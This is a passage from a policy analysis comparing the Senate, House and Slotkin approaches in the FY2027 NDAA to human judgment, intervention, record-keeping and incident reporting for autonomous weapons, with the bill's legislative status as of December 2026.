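| Human role | Appropriate judgment and supervision | Approval by Congress for fully autonomous weapons, and by an under secretary for high-consequence uses | Oversight, approval or a person in the loop, plus a check of targets for five years |
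| Exceptions | Waiver by the secretary, with notice to Congress within five days | Congress decides | Missile defense |

### What the Senate committee wrote

Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Coons introduced their bill on 8 June, the day the subcommittees began work on the NDAA. The Republican majority accepted its language into the base text of the draft, so a senator who disliked the language would have needed votes to remove it. The subcommittees closed all but one of their sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, so there is little public record of why members preferred this bill to Slotkin's. The full committee finished on 10 June, and its chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, sent the result to the Senate floor as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

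The draft mostly supports autonomous weapons. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and would create a new command for it. But it specifies what the weapons must be able to do in much more detail than Slotkin's clause does.

| | Slotkin's bill | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | No lethal force without it | The department must ensure that personnel exercise it |
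| Supervision | A condition of using lethal force | Something the weapon must allow |
| Stopping an attack | Required only on the strict reading | A way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safes that enable manual control |
| Records | No rule for ordinary attacks | The data and logic behind target selection |
| Senior review | Required through the 2023 directive | Written into the law |
| Incidents | No rule | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |

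The directive's central sentence is about how engineers design a weapon. The Senate draft would also cover how the military uses it, by requiring systems to be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". If a drone has an abort button but its operator has left the console, the design meets the requirement, but the unit is arguably employing the drone in a way that prevents anyone from exercising that responsibility in time. Adding "employed" would bring the draft closer to Slotkin's supervision requirement, although the draft would only require that people be able to supervise.

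Kelly added a provision to the bill meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Liang also traces substantial parts of the committee's text to the bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat.

Having the authority to decide on an attack is different from being responsible for its result, however. In 2003 the officer who ordered Patriot launchers "to ready" never decided to shoot at a Navy jet, but an Army board still held the officer responsible. The Pentagon might argue that it had met the new standard by naming a commander to answer for whatever the drone attacked. That would help stop everyone involved from blaming the software, but it would not amount to human authorization.

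#### Weapons that nobody can call back

The rules on intervention could have the largest practical effect, because they might forbid weapons that the loose reading of Slotkin's clause allows. The Senate draft requires methods for "intervention or termination" and fail-safes that let a person take manual control. Read literally, these requirements would rule out Horowitz's air-to-air missile, and also a drone like the V2U whenever jamming had cut its link.

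The Pentagon could argue that a timer that ends the drone's mission after an hour is a method of termination, even though no person triggers it. It is harder to argue that the drone has manual control, because it cannot provide that by itself. The department might answer that the controls only have to work while the link does, but an enemy could then remove the safeguard by jamming the link, just when the drone was most likely to meet something unexpected.

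Liang's account of the draft does not mention a waiver. If the final law had none, the Pentagon would have a strong reason to prefer the looser interpretation, because the stricter one would force it to give up some weapons. Slotkin's waiver has problems, but it would let the department admit that a weapon breaks the rule and keep using it. A narrow exception for weapons that must work without a link would probably be better than a general requirement that lawyers weaken through interpretation.

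#### Records and near misses

The records rule would address a problem that Slotkin's clause does not. People still disagree about whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya chose their own targets, and a log could have settled the question. But a loitering munition destroys its own memory on impact, so it would have to transmit the log first, and the jamming that makes autonomy useful can block the transmission. Even then, the unit that launched it could keep a record of what it knew at launch, such as the software version, the boundaries of the area and the types of target.

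The word "logic" is also hard to apply to trained models. If a program uses hand-written rules, the log can show which rule matched. For a trained model, the log can store the camera image, the label "tank" and the model's confidence, but none of these explains why the model mistook a truck for a tank. An investigator could still learn whether a person or the software selected the target, which mostly determines how the law applies.

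The incident repository would be useful because fatal mistakes are rare. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were too few to reveal every weakness in the system. Reports from crews who nearly fired at a friendly aircraft could have revealed more. But the repository would depend on people reporting their own errors. In US civil aviation, a confidential reporting program encourages this by giving pilots limited protection from penalties. Without similar protection, a drone operator might see little reason to report a near miss that nobody else had noticed.

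A repository could also provide some of the evidence that Slotkin's waiver requires, though not an error rate, because it would not count successful engagements.

#### A better way to cite the policy

Slotkin's compliance rule ties the legal duty to a document dated January 2023. The Senate draft writes the senior review process into the law, sets criteria for testing, and requires systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy". If that phrase means whatever policy is current, later improvements would have legal force, but the Pentagon could not drop the parts Congress had written into the law. Congress took a similar approach to the interrogation manual in 2015.

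There is a catch, because codifying the existing process might also codify the deputy secretary's power to waive senior review.

Congress could also make funding depend on compliance with the rules, as the committee does with other matters in the same bill. Sections 217 and 219 limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held when he fought Anthropic. Their headings do not connect the limits to autonomous weapons, but a similar section could withhold funds until the department sets up the incident repository.

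### A House bill that leaves the details to the Pentagon

On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved its own NDAA, H.R. 8800, and Trump signed NSPM-11, which orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The House bill also calls for updating the directive and requires the Pentagon to consider many of the issues in the Senate draft. Liang describes the House bill as less specific than the Senate draft and more deferential to the Pentagon.

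A requirement to take account of an issue demands little. The Pentagon could consider whether every autonomous weapon needs an abort button, conclude that some do not, and still comply with the law. The requirement would nevertheless add something to Trump's memorandum, because a later president could cancel the memorandum but not the statute. Members of Congress could also ask the department at a hearing what it had decided on each listed issue.

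The House bill's one clear advantage is that it would extend the directive to planning and targeting software such as Maven, though the Pentagon would decide what rules to apply.

The deference fits how the committee's leaders presented their bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* include a summary headed "Implementing President Trump's Peace Through Strength Agenda". A Republican majority that presents its bill this way is unlikely to want detailed limits on how the president's appointees run the Pentagon.

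Barrett tried to go further with an amendment, but it did not reach the floor. In the House, a resolution called a rule usually determines which amendments members may debate. The first rule for H.R. 8800 would have allowed 312 amendments, according to the July edition of the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but the House rejected it by 198 votes to 224 on 30 June. Members approved another rule by 214 to 211 on 21 July. They passed the bill the next day by 216 to 212, so it would have failed on a tie if two supporters had voted against it.

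These narrow votes are poor evidence of House members' views on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House also attached the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, a divisive elections measure, to the version it sent to the Senate. A member who wanted Barrett's limits could have opposed the package because of that measure alone.

### Where the defense bill stands in December 2026

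In mid-July, Democrats blocked the Senate's version from moving forward because they objected to how the administration was handling the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reported. This also held up limits on autonomous weapons that two of their own senior members had written.

By early December, Senate leaders were trying to pass the NDAA as part of a larger package. On 3 December, the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, took a first procedural step on a shell bill, whose contents the Senate can replace. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the bill might carry the NDAA, a farm bill and a stopgap measure to keep the government open after 11 December. Thune said the NDAA had "come together" in a way that would let it pass if there were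 another bill to carry it. That suggests the negotiators had settled most of their differences, though Thune did not mention autonomous weapons.

Iran was still the main obstacle. Senate Republicans were reportedly becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations there while funding new munitions. It was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept that limit. Thune thought the text might come out that weekend. But on Monday 7 December, Political Wire's *Thune Tests Johnson with Senate Megabill* (2026) quoted Punchbowl News describing the Senate as still assembling a "megabill" while House leaders balked.

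No compromise text appeared to be public at that point, so it was unclear whether the final bill would include the autonomous-weapons language. A late text would not be unusual. For fiscal 2026, the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a compromise text without a formal conference between the chambers, as they had for fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025. They published it on 8 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, and Trump signed it ten days later.

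A few people have most of the influence in this kind of negotiation. Other members usually vote on the whole agreement and have little chance to rewrite one section. Slotkin sits on the Senate committee but does not lead it. Reed is better placed to defend the text because he wrote much of it and is one of the committee's two leaders. Wicker's Republicans have already accepted it once.

The House's preference for leaving details to the Pentagon weighs against the Senate's rules on intervention, records and review, and so does the administration's approach. NSPM-11 leaves the directive for the Pentagon to revise every year. The House bill fits that plan, but the Senate's rules would limit what each revision could change. The administration therefore has a reason to favor the House version, whatever it thinks of human judgment as a principle.

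### What could survive

If the negotiators adopted the House language, Slotkin's limit would not become law in any form. The Pentagon would have to write a new policy, but its leaders could later revise it. Those leaders could also be replaced. Rosenberg and Rainey mention a *Washington Post* report that Trump had asked allies who might replace Hegseth.

The Senate language would keep the idea behind her clause, but probably not the requirement that someone supervise a weapon when it kills. Instead, the military would have to build weapons that people could stop, and keep records that would help investigators tell whether anyone had tried to stop them. Those duties might protect a soldier or civilian in the drone's path better than a second vague word beside "judgment" would.

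Congress could combine the two versions without much difficulty by ordering the Pentagon to update its directive and extend it to targeting software, as the House wants, but specifying what the update must contain. Senior review, realistic testing and records of target selection would be the easiest requirements to include, because an auditor could check them and none would stop a commander from using a drone beyond radio range. The rule on manual control would cause the most argument.

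Negotiators could also drop the section and put a few sentences about autonomous weapons in the explanatory statement that accompanies the final bill. The Pentagon generally pays attention to these statements because the committees that write them also write the next defense bill, but the statements lack the force of law. An instruction there to consider human judgment would change little for the department.

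Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so it would be surprising if it failed to pass one this time. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then expires, including S. 4113. Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, is expected to become speaker of the House that day. House Republicans who want to leave the rules to the Pentagon therefore have a reason to finish the NDAA now, while Democrats who want stricter limits might do better by waiting. If they wait, Slotkin would have to reintroduce her bill, and Trump could still veto it.
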